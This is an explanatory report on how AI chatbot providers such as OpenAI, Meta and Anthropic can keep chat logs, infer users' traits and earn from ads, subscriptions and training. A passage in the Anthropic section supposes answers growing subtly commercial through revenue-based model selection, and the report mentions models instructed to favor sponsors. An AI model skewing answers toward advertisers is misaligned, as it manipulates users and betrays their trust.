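# Economic incentives for AI providers to keep chat logs and profit from what they infer about users

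## What a provider can learn from conversations and how it can earn from it

People use AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude to ask, in ordinary language, about their illnesses, debts and quarrels as well as their homework. The company that runs a chatbot, its provider, receives every message because its systems produce the reply. It can keep the text, draw conclusions about the person who wrote it, and try to make money from both. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 1.2 billion people were using the assistant each week and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on it.

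### From one message to a profile

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user, Alice, who asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager for sick leave. She mentions that she woke up with a fever again and that she can still send a client handoff that night.

Their software processes such a chat in two steps. A small, cheap language model extracts what Alice stated and stores it as short factual records, each linked to the message behind it: she wants a sick-leave note edited, she has a recurring fever, she can finish the handoff tonight. The software then looks up related records from her earlier chats, and a stronger model proposes conclusions that she did not state. One is that she may feel pressure to work while ill, which the model gives a confidence of 78% (its own estimate, not a tested accuracy). Another is that she may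 have an ongoing health problem, which rests on little more than the word "again" and what the model learned about fevers from its training text. Monteiro and colleagues argue that even without these details, the request for a sick-leave email would let a model guess at Alice's role, her relationship with her manager and her health.

A conclusion of this kind, about a user but not stated by the user, is called an inference. (Engineers also use the word for running a model.) Income is as easy to infer as health. If a user says they work as a software engineer at Google, the same software may infer a salary of $180,000 to $250,000 from common knowledge of what large technology firms pay.

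Monteiro and colleagues built the software for research, to show 18 ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chat histories. The users reacted with more curiosity than distress. The software ran on commercially available models, so any provider could use the technique. The researchers processed at most 100 recent conversations per person because a full history would have taken too much time and money. They could not determine whether OpenAI or anyone else makes the same inferences, keeps them or uses them.

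### Memory, inference and retention

Memory is the store of facts from earlier chats that an assistant reuses in later ones. If ChatGPT saves the fact that Alice has a recurring fever and considers it when she asks about exercise a week later, it is using memory without inferring anything new about her.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had requested their own data under European privacy law and donated it. The system had created 96% of the entries without an explicit request, judging by the absence of phrases such as "remember" or "note that". About half (52%) held psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure in major career decisions. Most entries (84%) had a direct basis in what the user had written, but the other 16% did not, so the memory store may hold inferences alongside stated facts.

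Retention is how long a provider keeps a conversation, or data derived from it, and for which purposes. One email can leave several traces: the chat itself, a saved memory, an uploaded file, a list of topics for choosing advertisements, and perhaps an inferred trait. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory does not remove mentions of the fact from past chats. Deleting a chat does not automatically delete separately saved files either, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Users can also clear the data used for their advertisements, but according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* this does not affect their chats. To remove all record of her fever, Alice has to find and delete each trace.

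Deleting the obvious record of a fact may not erase it, even within a single chat. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, removed a sensitive fact from the saved memories of Microsoft's Copilot and asked the assistant to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the fact, then referred to it in a later exchange, because the chat history still contained it. In Gemini, Ohrimenko deleted the messages that placed a user in Paris, but the remaining conversation still revealed the location.

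This happens because each reply draws on earlier messages, so a fact can survive in any reply the model wrote with that fact in its context, and in later replies that drew on that one. Ohrimenko therefore counts a message as deleted only when everything derived from it is gone too. These are single demonstrations and give no failure rate. They also concern what the assistant can still use, not what remains on a company's servers. But the same reasoning applies to inferences. A conclusion can remain after the chat it came from is deleted, and a provider that erases the conclusion but keeps the chat can draw it again.

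### Six ways to earn from a conversation

Some ways of earning from chats depend on a long record of the user, while others would work even if the provider kept nothing after the chat ended.

| Source of income | Must the provider keep the log? | Does it need an inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions that memory makes harder to leave | Yes, or facts taken from it | No |
| Training data for better models | Yes, until training | No |
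| Contextual advertising | No | Not necessarily |
| Personalized advertising | Yes, or a profile taken from it | Usually |
| Commissions on purchases | No, only a record of the sale | No |
| Sale or sharing of data | Yes, or a profile taken from it | No, but inferences can be part of the goods |

Subscriptions are a source of income for providers with and without advertising. OpenAI presents memory as a convenience that spares users from repeating themselves. It also helps keep subscribers, because one who moves to a rival has to start over unless she can take the stored facts with her. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have a memory feature, as Dash and colleagues note, so all three providers have this reason to keep something from past chats.

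A provider earns money from training data indirectly, by using it to build a better model that attracts more customers. OpenAI may train on chats and remembered information from personal accounts while "Improve the model for everyone" is on, but by default it excludes the content of business workspaces. That setting is separate from the memory controls, so a user who has switched memory off may still be supplying training data. The provider needs the text for training, but doesn't need to know anything about the particular user who wrote it.

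Contextual advertising means choosing an ad based only on the current conversation or page. The word "fever" in Alice's email would be enough to place an ad for cold medicine under it, though ChatGPT should show her no ads there because OpenAI rules them out near personal health topics. The provider can delete the chat afterwards and still bill the advertiser. Contextual advertising can still involve inference, however. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's ad system interprets a user's intent across several messages before it runs an auction, so it may act on something the user never stated.

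In personalized advertising, the provider chooses ads based partly on a person's past behavior, chats or inferred traits. OpenAI may use past chats, memory and earlier reactions to ads when a user has personalization switched on. The ads can also appear outside the chat. Meta says it may use people's interactions with its AI to personalize ads across its platforms, including Facebook and Instagram (Qiu and Mei, 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*). Once a provider has a profile, it can target ads without the original log, so a rule that forces companies to delete chats quickly will do little about profiling unless it also covers what they derived from the chats.

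A commission is a share of the price when a user buys something through the assistant. Qiu and Mei list checkout or instant-purchase features from OpenAI, Microsoft and the search company Perplexity as of May 2026. The provider needs only a record of the sale to collect a commission. But commissions give the provider a financial interest in whether the user buys, and they are similar to sponsored recommendations, in which the assistant suggests a product because someone pays for it. Perplexity states that advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products.

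The remaining option is to sell or share the data. OpenAI says that it never sells user data and does not share conversations with advertisers, and Instagram tells its users that Meta, its owner, does not sell their information. Even if these claims are true, a company can still earn a great deal from what users reveal, because an advertising platform sells advertisers the chance to reach a certain kind of person without giving them the person's profile.

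According to Qiu and Mei, Anthropic states that Claude will not show sponsored links, that advertisers will not influence its responses, and that it will not include product placements nobody asked for. These commitments rule out both ways of earning from advertising, as well as paid recommendations. Anthropic can still earn from subscriptions and training data, and each gives it a reason to keep logs.

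### How search and social advertising work

Most of the systems used for chatbot ads come from older kinds of online advertising. The United Kingdom described those systems in its note for the OECD's *Competition in Digital Advertising Markets* (2020), drawing on a study by its competition authority.

A search engine sells the space next to its results anew each time someone searches. Advertisers choose keywords and bid the most they would pay for a click. The search engine multiplies each bid by a weight for the quality and relevance of the ad, and the highest product wins. The winner does not pay its own bid. It pays just enough to match the runner-up, which makes this a second-price auction:

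price per click = (runner-up's bid × runner-up's weight) ÷ winner's weight

Suppose one pharmacy bids $2.00 with a weight of 0.5, and another bids $1.50 with a weight of 0.8. Their scores are 1.00 and 1.20, so the lower bidder wins and pays 1.00 ÷ 0.8, or $1.25. Relevance is worth money to both sides because it lowers the advertiser's price and gives the search engine an ad that people are more likely to click. Google judges the context from the search terms, the person's location, the device, the time of day and "other user signals and attributes".

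People scrolling through a social network usually haven't asked for anything, so the platform has to predict what might interest them. On Instagram, advertisers first choose an audience by age, location or interests, or upload a list of existing customers and ask for similar people. An auction then ranks the ads on the bid, the quality of the ad and the estimated chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as visit a website. Meta may base that estimate on the person's activity on and off its services. Search advertisers normally pay per click, while display advertisers, including those on social networks, mostly pay per thousand views.

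Personal data matters much more in the second business than in the first. In search, the query is the most valuable information for choosing an ad, and contextual advertising performs well with little else. The OECD note cites an experiment in which Google stopped using demographic data, inferred interests and lists of past site visitors to target search ads. Removing each one reduced revenue from the ads by between 0 and 5%. The figures come from Google, which had an interest in the regulator's conclusion, and they don't cover social networks, where the same note found that large stores of user data give a platform a competitive advantage.

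Advertisers also want proof that their ads lead to sales. Meta's *Conversions API* lets a shop's server send Meta records of purchases, including offline ones. Meta matches these records to the ads people saw, reports the results and uses the data to improve targeting. ChatGPT now has an equivalent, described in OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement*, which lets advertisers report purchases and registrations that follow a click. OpenAI promises users that advertisers receive only aggregated figures. But the shop also sends data to the platform, so a provider that already holds someone's chats can learn what that person went on to buy.

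Chatbot users state what they need, as they do to a search engine, and the provider can link months of their conversations to one account, as a social network does with clicks and likes. The more value this history adds to the current request, the stronger the provider's incentive to keep logs and build profiles.

### Three views

Some people who accept all of this still think advertising should fund chatbots, because running them is expensive and many users will not or cannot pay. OpenAI argues that ads can support free and low-cost access while staying separate from the answers.

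Others want no advertising in assistants at all. They argue that people tell a chatbot things they would not type into a search box, and that a company paid by advertisers will eventually have reason to skew its answers or prolong conversations. Anthropic has put this position into practice by committing to remain ad-free.

The third view puts less weight on the business model. Its supporters want the law to limit what any provider may infer about users, how long it may keep those inferences and what it may use them for. They argue that subscriptions and training also give providers a reason to keep logs, and that a company can withdraw a promise. This view can be combined with either of the others. For example, a legislature could allow contextual ads in chatbots and restrict personalized ones.

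## The case for funding chatbots with advertising

OpenAI published its case for advertising on January 16, 2026, about three weeks before it showed the first ad. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo argued that access to AI will decide whether the technology expands opportunity or reinforces existing divides. Ads would let people on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan use ChatGPT with fewer limits. The more expensive plans would have no ads.

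OpenAI says on its help page about ads that free users can switch ads off without paying, but will then get fewer messages a day and lose tools such as image generation. Go subscribers do not have this option. To avoid ads, they have to upgrade, or drop back to the free plan and switch ads off there.

Most people seem willing to put up with ads on these terms. The research firm Forrester polled 409 users for *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, and 83% expected to keep using free assistants that carried ads. This shows tolerance rather than enthusiasm, but tolerance is enough for the argument from access.

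Lower-income users may see more of the ads that fund free access to chatbots. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that Emma Lurie and colleagues created 91 simulated ChatGPT accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial groups, and collected 3,602 ads over more than 127,000 conversations. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2% with each extra $1,000 of median household income. If that rate holds across the whole range, an account representing a median income $50,000 higher has odds about 64% lower. Richer people buying ad-free subscriptions can't explain the pattern, because the accounts were simulated. The researchers do not know the cause, and they found no significant difference by race.

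### Are the ads useful?

The second argument is that a chatbot can show better ads than a search engine. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) points out that people tell ChatGPT their goals, priorities and constraints, whereas they give a search engine a few keywords. Someone planning a trip might see an ad for a hotel that suits their budget and dates. OpenAI also expects small businesses to benefit, since well-matched ads could bring them customers who had never heard of them.

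Most of the published evidence is about advertisers. One measurement firm found that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per customer attributed to ChatGPT ads than its average for search ads, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), on the news site Newsroom America. Another firm found a statistically significant rise in purchases for the wellness brand Dose. OpenAI selected these examples, and both firms sell measurement services to advertisers. The WeightWatchers figure is also weaker because crediting a sale to an ad does not show that the ad caused it.

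OpenAI has offered less evidence that ads benefit users. In a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), it reported low dismissal rates and no impact on its measures of consumer trust, but didn't publish the numbers. A low dismissal rate is weak evidence that users valued the ads, because people can ignore a useless ad without dismissing it.

### OpenAI's principles

The third argument is that a company can keep ads apart from answers. OpenAI published five principles in January:

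- **Mission alignment:** advertising supports the company's mission by making AI more accessible.
- **Answer independence:** ads do not influence answers, and they are always labelled and separate.
- **Conversation privacy:** OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them users' data.
- **Choice and control:** users can turn off personalization and clear their ad data, and they will always have some way to avoid ads.
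- **Long-term value:** OpenAI does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue.

Simo also gave a reason to expect the company to keep to them. OpenAI's long-term business is products that people value enough to pay for, and a chatbot whose advice is for sale would be worth less to subscribers as well. This reasoning is sound as long as users would notice worse answers and leave, but the incentive protects them much less against small changes that nobody can see.

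### From a test to 89 countries

The program grew quickly after the test began on February 9.

| Date in 2026 | Reach | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| February 9 | United States | Ads below answers for logged-in adults on Free and Go |
| March 26 | Canada, Australia and New Zealand announced | More than 600 advertisers |
| May 5 | United States | Ads Manager, where businesses buy ads themselves |
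| May 7 | Five more countries announced, including the UK, Brazil and Japan | Wider pilot |
| August 31 | Over 40 countries | Tens of thousands of advertisers |
| September 16 | No change announced | Test of Sponsored Agents |
| October 5 | No change announced | Visual ads during image generation, with testing to start in the US |
| Later in October | 89 countries | Over 100,000 advertisers |

The count of 600 comes from Reuters, cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Advertising to More Markets After US Pilot*. With Ads Manager, OpenAI also dropped a $50,000 minimum spend, which opened the platform to small firms, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads had reached a revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $1 billion by the end of August.

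### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

An advertiser writes an ad card with a title of up to 50 characters and a description of up to 100. It sets a bid and adds "context hints", which are plain-language notes on what it offers, who might find it useful and when. Users never see the hints. OpenAI's system also uses the text of the web page the ad links to.

OpenAI described in October 2026 what happens once a user sends a message:

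1. The ad system turns the context of the chat into search queries and embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. It looks these up in an index of ads, which returns a set of candidates.
3. A language model nominates the ads that suit the conversation.
4. An auction ranks the nominated ads.
5. The winning card appears below the answer with a label.

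All of this happens outside the system that writes the answer. The ad system uses information from the chat to match the ad to what the user and ChatGPT have discussed. OpenAI promises that no information passes the other way. ChatGPT has no access to the ad a user is shown unless the user selects "Ask ChatGPT" to ask about it.

Searching by meaning lets the system find products that the user did not ask for. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) reproduces an example that Lurie and colleagues recorded, in which ChatGPT showed ads for workout services, fitness equipment and meal delivery in response to the question "How can I build muscle?" The question did not mention food, but the answer discussed protein, and the meal-kit company HelloFresh sells high-protein meals.

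Zhang and colleagues also tested how much context hints matter by ranking the same ads with and without them. They used their own ranking models because OpenAI's are not public. Adding hints moved an ad up by between 0.56 and 1.16 places on average, depending on the dataset, and raised its chance of coming first by 5 to 14 percentage points. On average, hints describing a kind of customer worked about as well as hints describing the product. An advertiser can therefore ask for "people trying to build muscle" and leave the system to identify them from the conversation.

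OpenAI sells ads in ChatGPT through a second-price auction that weights bids by relevance, like the auction for search ads. In its guide for advertisers, OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 per click.

Since the launch, OpenAI has changed its description of how it ranks ads. In February it told users that when there were several advertisers, it would first show the one most relevant to the chat. Its help page now lists both relevance and advertisers' bids as factors, and says the system chooses ads on "expected relevance and outcomes", where an outcome can be a purchase.

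### What users control and what advertisers receive

A user who turns off personalization still gets ads, but OpenAI chooses them based on the current thread and basic context such as language and general location. It stops using other chats, the user's ad history and the list of topics it keeps for ads. A separate switch controls the use of past chats and memory. Users can also hide an ad, ask why they are seeing it, or clear their ad data, which OpenAI removes from its servers within 30 days. Temporary Chats carry no ads. In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, OpenAI has launched without personalized ads.

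With personalization on, OpenAI may use the current thread for ads, "including personalized model responses". If ChatGPT remembers that a user has two small children and suggests a family hotel when she asks about Lisbon, the ad system can use what the reply reveals about her children, even though she didn't mention them in this chat.

Two of OpenAI's protections depend on inferences. The company shows no ads to accounts it believes belong to people under 18, and it estimates age partly from the times of day someone uses ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss. It also keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics, which requires it to recognize those conversations. Similarly, a provider that wants to avoid advertising to distressed people needs some way to tell who is distressed.

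Advertisers receive aggregated figures on how often an ad appeared, how many people clicked, what it cost and how many purchases followed. The figures include no names or email addresses, according to OpenAI. If a user writes to an advertiser through an ad, the advertiser sees only those messages. But an advertiser can still infer something from a click, because it knows which audience it described in its hints. A company that asked for people training for their first marathon can guess why a visitor came, but only roughly, because OpenAI treats hints as guidance, not strict rules.

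### What OpenAI added after the launch

The February test used information from inside ChatGPT. OpenAI has since added data from elsewhere. It uses purchase records from advertisers to measure campaigns and to target ads at people likely to buy. OpenAI has also turned marketing cookies on by default. Companies use these small browser files to recognize a visitor on other websites and to measure or target ads there.

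Advertisers can also buy through outside ad exchanges and buying platforms. When OpenAI announced its self-serve tools, it named technology partners including Criteo and StackAdapt. These partners help with budgets and bids, while OpenAI's own system decides who sees each ad, so outside firms can take part in the market without receiving anyone's chats.

Customer lists are a larger departure from ads based on conversations. In October, the news site 404 Media tested ChatGPT's ad system by buying two ads (Cox, 2026, *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*). Both warned that ChatGPT "isn't private" and linked to the site's report on contractors who read users' chats. In its context hints, 404 Media asked to reach people discussing privacy or current technology. The ads ran, so OpenAI's review let through criticism of the company.

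Ads Manager also let 404 Media build an "audience" by uploading email addresses, phone numbers or the advertising identifiers of Android phones. OpenAI checks which of them belong to ChatGPT users, and the advertiser can then show ads to that group or exclude it. The uploads can contain plain addresses or hashed ones, which have been converted into codes that can still be matched. OpenAI told Cox that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours.

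OpenAI promised in February to prevent narrow targeting, and it requires a list to match at least 25,000 users before an advertiser can aim ads at it. Advertisers can use smaller lists to exclude people. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) quotes a reply from OpenAI saying that advertisers cannot see which individuals matched. The minimum makes it hard to single out one person, but it does little to stop a large retailer or a data broker, whose lists run to millions.

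Cox notes that this kind of targeting is fairly standard in online advertising, and that many ChatGPT users may not know about it. OpenAI tells them on its help page that advertisers' "targeting selections" can affect which ads they see, but doesn't explain that one such selection is a list that may contain their phone number. It also doesn't say there whether turning off personalization removes them from such lists.

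In September OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, in which a user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business pays for. The persuasion happens in a separate chat, which is consistent with keeping ads out of ChatGPT's answers. Unlike a labelled card, the agent also lets the advertiser ask the user about her needs and get her answers directly.

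OpenAI has loosened some of its early limits on ads. The test began with logged-in adults, but by May US advertisers could reach people who had not logged in, according to Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'*. In January OpenAI ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health". *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company was allowing some health and finance advertisers and had changed its ad rules four times since March. It still bans political ads and keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, though that ban evidently doesn't cover a question about building muscle.

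### Meta uses chats for ads in its other apps

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use AI chats for personalization, and the change took effect on December 16. Meta's example was a person who chats with Meta AI about hiking and later sees hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or ads for boots. Users can adjust their ad preferences, but the only way to opt out of this use of their chats is to not use Meta AI.

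Meta says it does not show ads based on conversations about users' religious or political views, sexual orientation, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. As with OpenAI's rules, the protection depends on how the company decides which conversations fall under these subjects. A request for low-salt recipes may reveal a heart condition without mentioning one, and Meta has not published the test it would use to classify such a request.

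Meta does not appear to sell placement in Meta AI's replies, and Qiu and Mei found no official disclosure of the practice as of May 2026. Users therefore have less reason to suspect that an advertiser paid for a recommendation, but they are also less likely to notice how Meta uses their conversations. ChatGPT shows an ad below the exchange that prompted it, whereas an ad prompted by a Meta AI chat may appear on Instagram days later, among ads that Meta chose on other grounds. A company can keep advertisers from influencing its answers without limiting its use of chats, and vice versa.

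### Google, Microsoft and xAI

Google sells ads in AI search, but its Gemini app has carried none. AI search includes the short AI Overviews above ordinary results and AI Mode, where people can ask follow-up questions. Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app, as Fortune (2026) reported, but in the spring Search Engine Land noted that the company was not ruling them out. In May, Qiu and Mei found no official documentation of an ad product in the app.

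Ads are about as common in ChatGPT as in AI Mode when people ask about things to buy. Kitson (2026) reports in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries* that the search marketing firm SE Ranking ran 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found ads on 25 to 30% of commercial queries. Lurie and colleagues saw far fewer in their audit, roughly one ad for every 35 conversations. The two studies used different prompts and accounts, so their figures do not show a trend.

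Qiu and Mei report that, according to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot shows paid ads separately from the assistant's response. In November, Zhang and colleagues listed ChatGPT, Copilot and Google's AI search as carrying sponsored content. As of May, Qiu and Mei had found no official description of a paid ad product for xAI's chatbot, Grok.

Google and Microsoft already had search engines, advertisers and ad auctions, so ads in their AI products extend an existing business. Google can also more easily afford to keep the Gemini app ad-free because its other products can pay for it. Users cannot tell from the lack of ads alone how Google uses their Gemini chats.

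### Which promises can outsiders check?

Critics object that the separation between ads and answers is only a promise. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) argues that users cannot check whether a company has adjusted an answer. The day after the US test began, the writer John Battelle observed in *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026) that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and buying models later.

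Anyone with an account can check how ChatGPT's ads are labeled and placed. Lurie and colleagues found the ads clearly separated from ChatGPT's text in the early phase they studied. Repeating their study with sensitive prompts would show whether ads appear near conversations about illness or politics. Outsiders can also buy an ad, as 404 Media did, to see what targeting OpenAI offers. They can compare versions of OpenAI's published principles and help pages to see what it has changed, such as the rules on health advertisers.

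Jazlan and Vekaria (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed a sensitive prompt into 20 popular chatbots and recorded what the chatbots' websites sent to other companies. Seventeen shared information with at least one third party, and 15 sent conversation addresses or identifiers to advertising, analytics or social media companies. Three sent readable pieces of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay a visit. Few chatbots carried ads at that time, so most of the 17 were probably ad-free. A provider that promises to keep chats from advertisers could also still share them with analytics companies.

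Answer independence is harder to test. OpenAI offers its free plan with and without ads, so a researcher could put the same questions to both kinds of account and compare how often ChatGPT recommends each advertiser's products. Replies to the same question vary, so the researcher would need to ask each one many times. The comparison could reveal a system that changes answers when it has an ad to show, but it would miss a bias that OpenAI had trained into the model, because both kinds of account use the same model. To detect such a bias, a researcher would have to compare answers about a company before and after it began to advertise, and rule out other reasons for the change.

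None of these methods can show what happens on a provider's servers, including which past chats contributed to an ad, what the system inferred from them, or whether the company deletes ad data within 30 days and customer lists within 24 hours. OpenAI is developing pilots in which the verification firms DoubleVerify and IAS evaluate "brand suitability" for advertisers, meaning whether ads appear next to content that an advertiser would want to avoid. An auditor or regulator would need access to the ad system's records to verify the promises made to users.

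## The cases for ad-free assistants and for legal limits

People argued against funding search engines with advertising long before chatbots existed. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, which described a prototype of Google, Stanford doctoral students Brin and Page (1998) predicted that engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". When they searched for "cellular phone" on their prototype, one of the top results was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. The study ranked highly because the software estimated each page's importance based on links from other pages. An engine that sold ads to phone companies would have had trouble justifying that result to them.

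Brin and Page expected users to rebel against obvious bias. The search engine OpenText had reportedly sold the top places in its results, and the outcry helped to ruin it. Brin and Page worried more about small adjustments, such as ranking friendly companies slightly higher and competitors slightly lower, because even experts would find these hard to detect. They also thought that ads could give a search company a reason to leave its results poor. When they searched for a large airline by name, one major engine did not return its homepage. The airline had bought an expensive ad linked to that search, and would not have needed it if the engine had worked better.

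Google later built its business on search ads. Critics of advertising can cite this as proof that good intentions give way to revenue. Defenders can answer that labelled ads have paid for a search engine that billions of people use for free. But the small adjustments that worried Brin and Page would be even harder to notice in a chatbot, which usually gives one answer in its own words instead of a list of links that the user can compare.

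### Anthropic's pledge and the route from ads to answers

On February 4, 2026, five days before OpenAI began testing ads, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of them. It also had a commercial reason. Axios' *Anthropic pledges ad-free Claude, with a Super Bowl shot at ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company promoted the pledge with a Super Bowl commercial aimed at rivals that were adding ads.

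Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant with no stake in advertising would ask about stress, habits and the user's sleeping environment. One that depends on ads would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Helping and selling are often compatible, but the user can't tell when they conflict.

OpenAI's answer is to keep the ad system separate from the one that writes replies. Anthropic objects that ads kept separate from replies still reward a company for getting people to spend more time with the assistant and return more often, whereas the most helpful conversation may be a short one. It adds that developers still don't fully understand how the goals they set for a model turn into specific behavior, so an incentive to sell ads could have unintended effects.

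Suppose a company keeps ad data away from its model but chooses between two new versions partly by revenue per user. The version whose answers mention more products may bring in more ad clicks and be chosen. If the company repeats this choice with every release, the answers will become more commercial even if no one decides to bias them. This is probably the most serious version of the worry, because the company could still honestly say that advertisers do not influence its answers.

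Anthropic accepts that ads that users explicitly choose to see might avoid some of these problems. It rejects them anyway because it thinks advertising incentives "tend to expand over time" once a company has built them into its revenue targets. Anthropic still wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings from start to finish when a user asks, and it does not rule out taking a commission on them.

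### Zoë Hitzig's objection

The economist Zoë Hitzig spent two years at OpenAI, working on how it built and priced its models and on early safety policies. She resigned on February 9, the day OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

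Hitzig is concerned about the archive of private thoughts that people have given ChatGPT. They shared these thoughts partly because they believed it had no hidden agenda. She argues that advertising based on that archive could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand. She does not think ads are wrong in themselves, and she expected OpenAI's first ads to follow its principles, but she doubted that later ones would.

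Hitzig cites Facebook as a precedent. The company once promised users control over their data and a vote on changes to its policies, but later abolished the votes. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, found that privacy changes Facebook had presented as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig blames gradual pressure from a business that earned more the longer people stayed.

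OpenAI's conduct since February supports part of her prediction. It has expanded who sees ads, accepted some health and finance advertisers, and let advertisers target users with customer lists. Nobody has shown that ads have changed ChatGPT's answers. Experiments in which researchers instruct models to favor sponsors can show that such bias is possible, but not that OpenAI has introduced it.

Hitzig rejects the choice between ads and an assistant that only richer people can afford, and proposes three alternatives:

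- **Cross-subsidy:** businesses that use AI for work they once paid people to do would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. US telephone companies already pay into a fund that keeps service affordable in rural areas and for low-income households.
- **Binding oversight:** a company could carry ads if a board of independent experts and users' representatives had the power to decide which conversations it may use for targeting. German law already requires large companies to give workers up to half the seats on their supervisory boards.
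- **A data trust or cooperative:** an independent body with a legal duty to users would control their data. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, decide case by case whether researchers may use their health records.

A single company would struggle to impose the surcharge, because its business customers could move to a cheaper rival. The US telephone fund avoids this problem because the law requires every carrier to contribute. A company could set up the board by itself, but would have to give up the power to overrule or abolish it. Two of the three proposals therefore work better with legal backing, although Hitzig presents them as ways to fund and govern a product.

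### What giving up ads does not solve

Subscriptions exclude people who cannot pay. Hitzig noted that the top plans for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month. Anthropic offers a free version of Claude, and says it has provided tools and training to educators in more than 60 countries and discounts to nonprofits. The educator and nonprofit programs help institutions more than they help someone on a low income who keeps reaching the free plan's message limit. Anthropic says it may consider cheaper subscriptions and regional prices, but the pledge does not commit it to either.

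Anthropic also gives up less by refusing ads than a consumer company would, because more than 80% of its revenue comes from business clients, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. This makes the pledge easier to keep, but it also makes Anthropic a poor test of whether an ad-free assistant could serve a billion people, most of whom pay nothing.

A company can withdraw a promise. Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called ads a "last resort" about two years before the company introduced them. Anthropic has pledged that Claude "will remain ad-free", but also that it will be transparent about its reasons if it needs to revisit its approach. The pledge gives users no power to stop such a change.

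The pledge also covers only advertising. An ad-free company still gains from keeping conversations to train better models, and Anthropic has lengthened the time it keeps chats that users let it train on. Anthropic supports the pledge with its own analysis of Claude conversations, which found that an appreciable share were sensitive or deeply personal. It says it kept the data private and anonymous, but the analysis was possible only because its systems can process what users write, and the company relies on its own rules to limit what else it learns.

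### Why promises may not be enough

People who favor legal limits start from this gap. They argue that competition will not make companies protect privacy well, whether the companies sell ads or subscriptions, because users cannot see what they are giving up, compare offers or leave when the terms get worse, as customers in a working market can.

Users cannot see most inferences. If Alice asks for a sick-leave email, she can't tell whether the provider has concluded that she is chronically ill, so she can't compare two providers on that point or demand a better price for it. A company that draws fewer conclusions about its users therefore gains few customers, because rivals can falsely claim to do the same without anyone noticing.

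The law professor Theodore Christakis compared how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek treat conversations, covering training, review by employees, advertising, sharing and long-term profiles. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026) summarizes the study's conclusion that terms of service reserving broad rights for the provider cannot by themselves justify users' trust when conversations contain intimate information. This conclusion applies to Claude as much as to chatbots with ads.

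Even business customers with lawyers have trouble checking whether a provider keeps its privacy promises. Some companies that run AI models for others offer "zero data retention", meaning they commit not to keep a request after answering it. In November 2026, the security firm Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several of these companies, including failures involving requests sent under this commitment. The marketplace OpenRouter then stopped treating 125 of its listed services as eligible for the label, according to *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026).

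Terms can also change after people depend on a service. A user choosing her first chatbot can refuse one that uses her chats for ads. If her chatbot adopts that practice two years later, leaving may mean losing everything the assistant remembers about her. A company can therefore impose on existing users terms that new users would have rejected. Meta made such a change for people who already relied on Meta AI when it began using their chats for personalization.

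### How one person's data reveals another's

The remaining problem would exist even if users understood every inference and no company ever changed its terms. People resemble their relatives, neighbors and colleagues, so a company can use one person's data to infer things about others. Economists call this a data externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a market with this externality and finds that it makes personal data too cheap.

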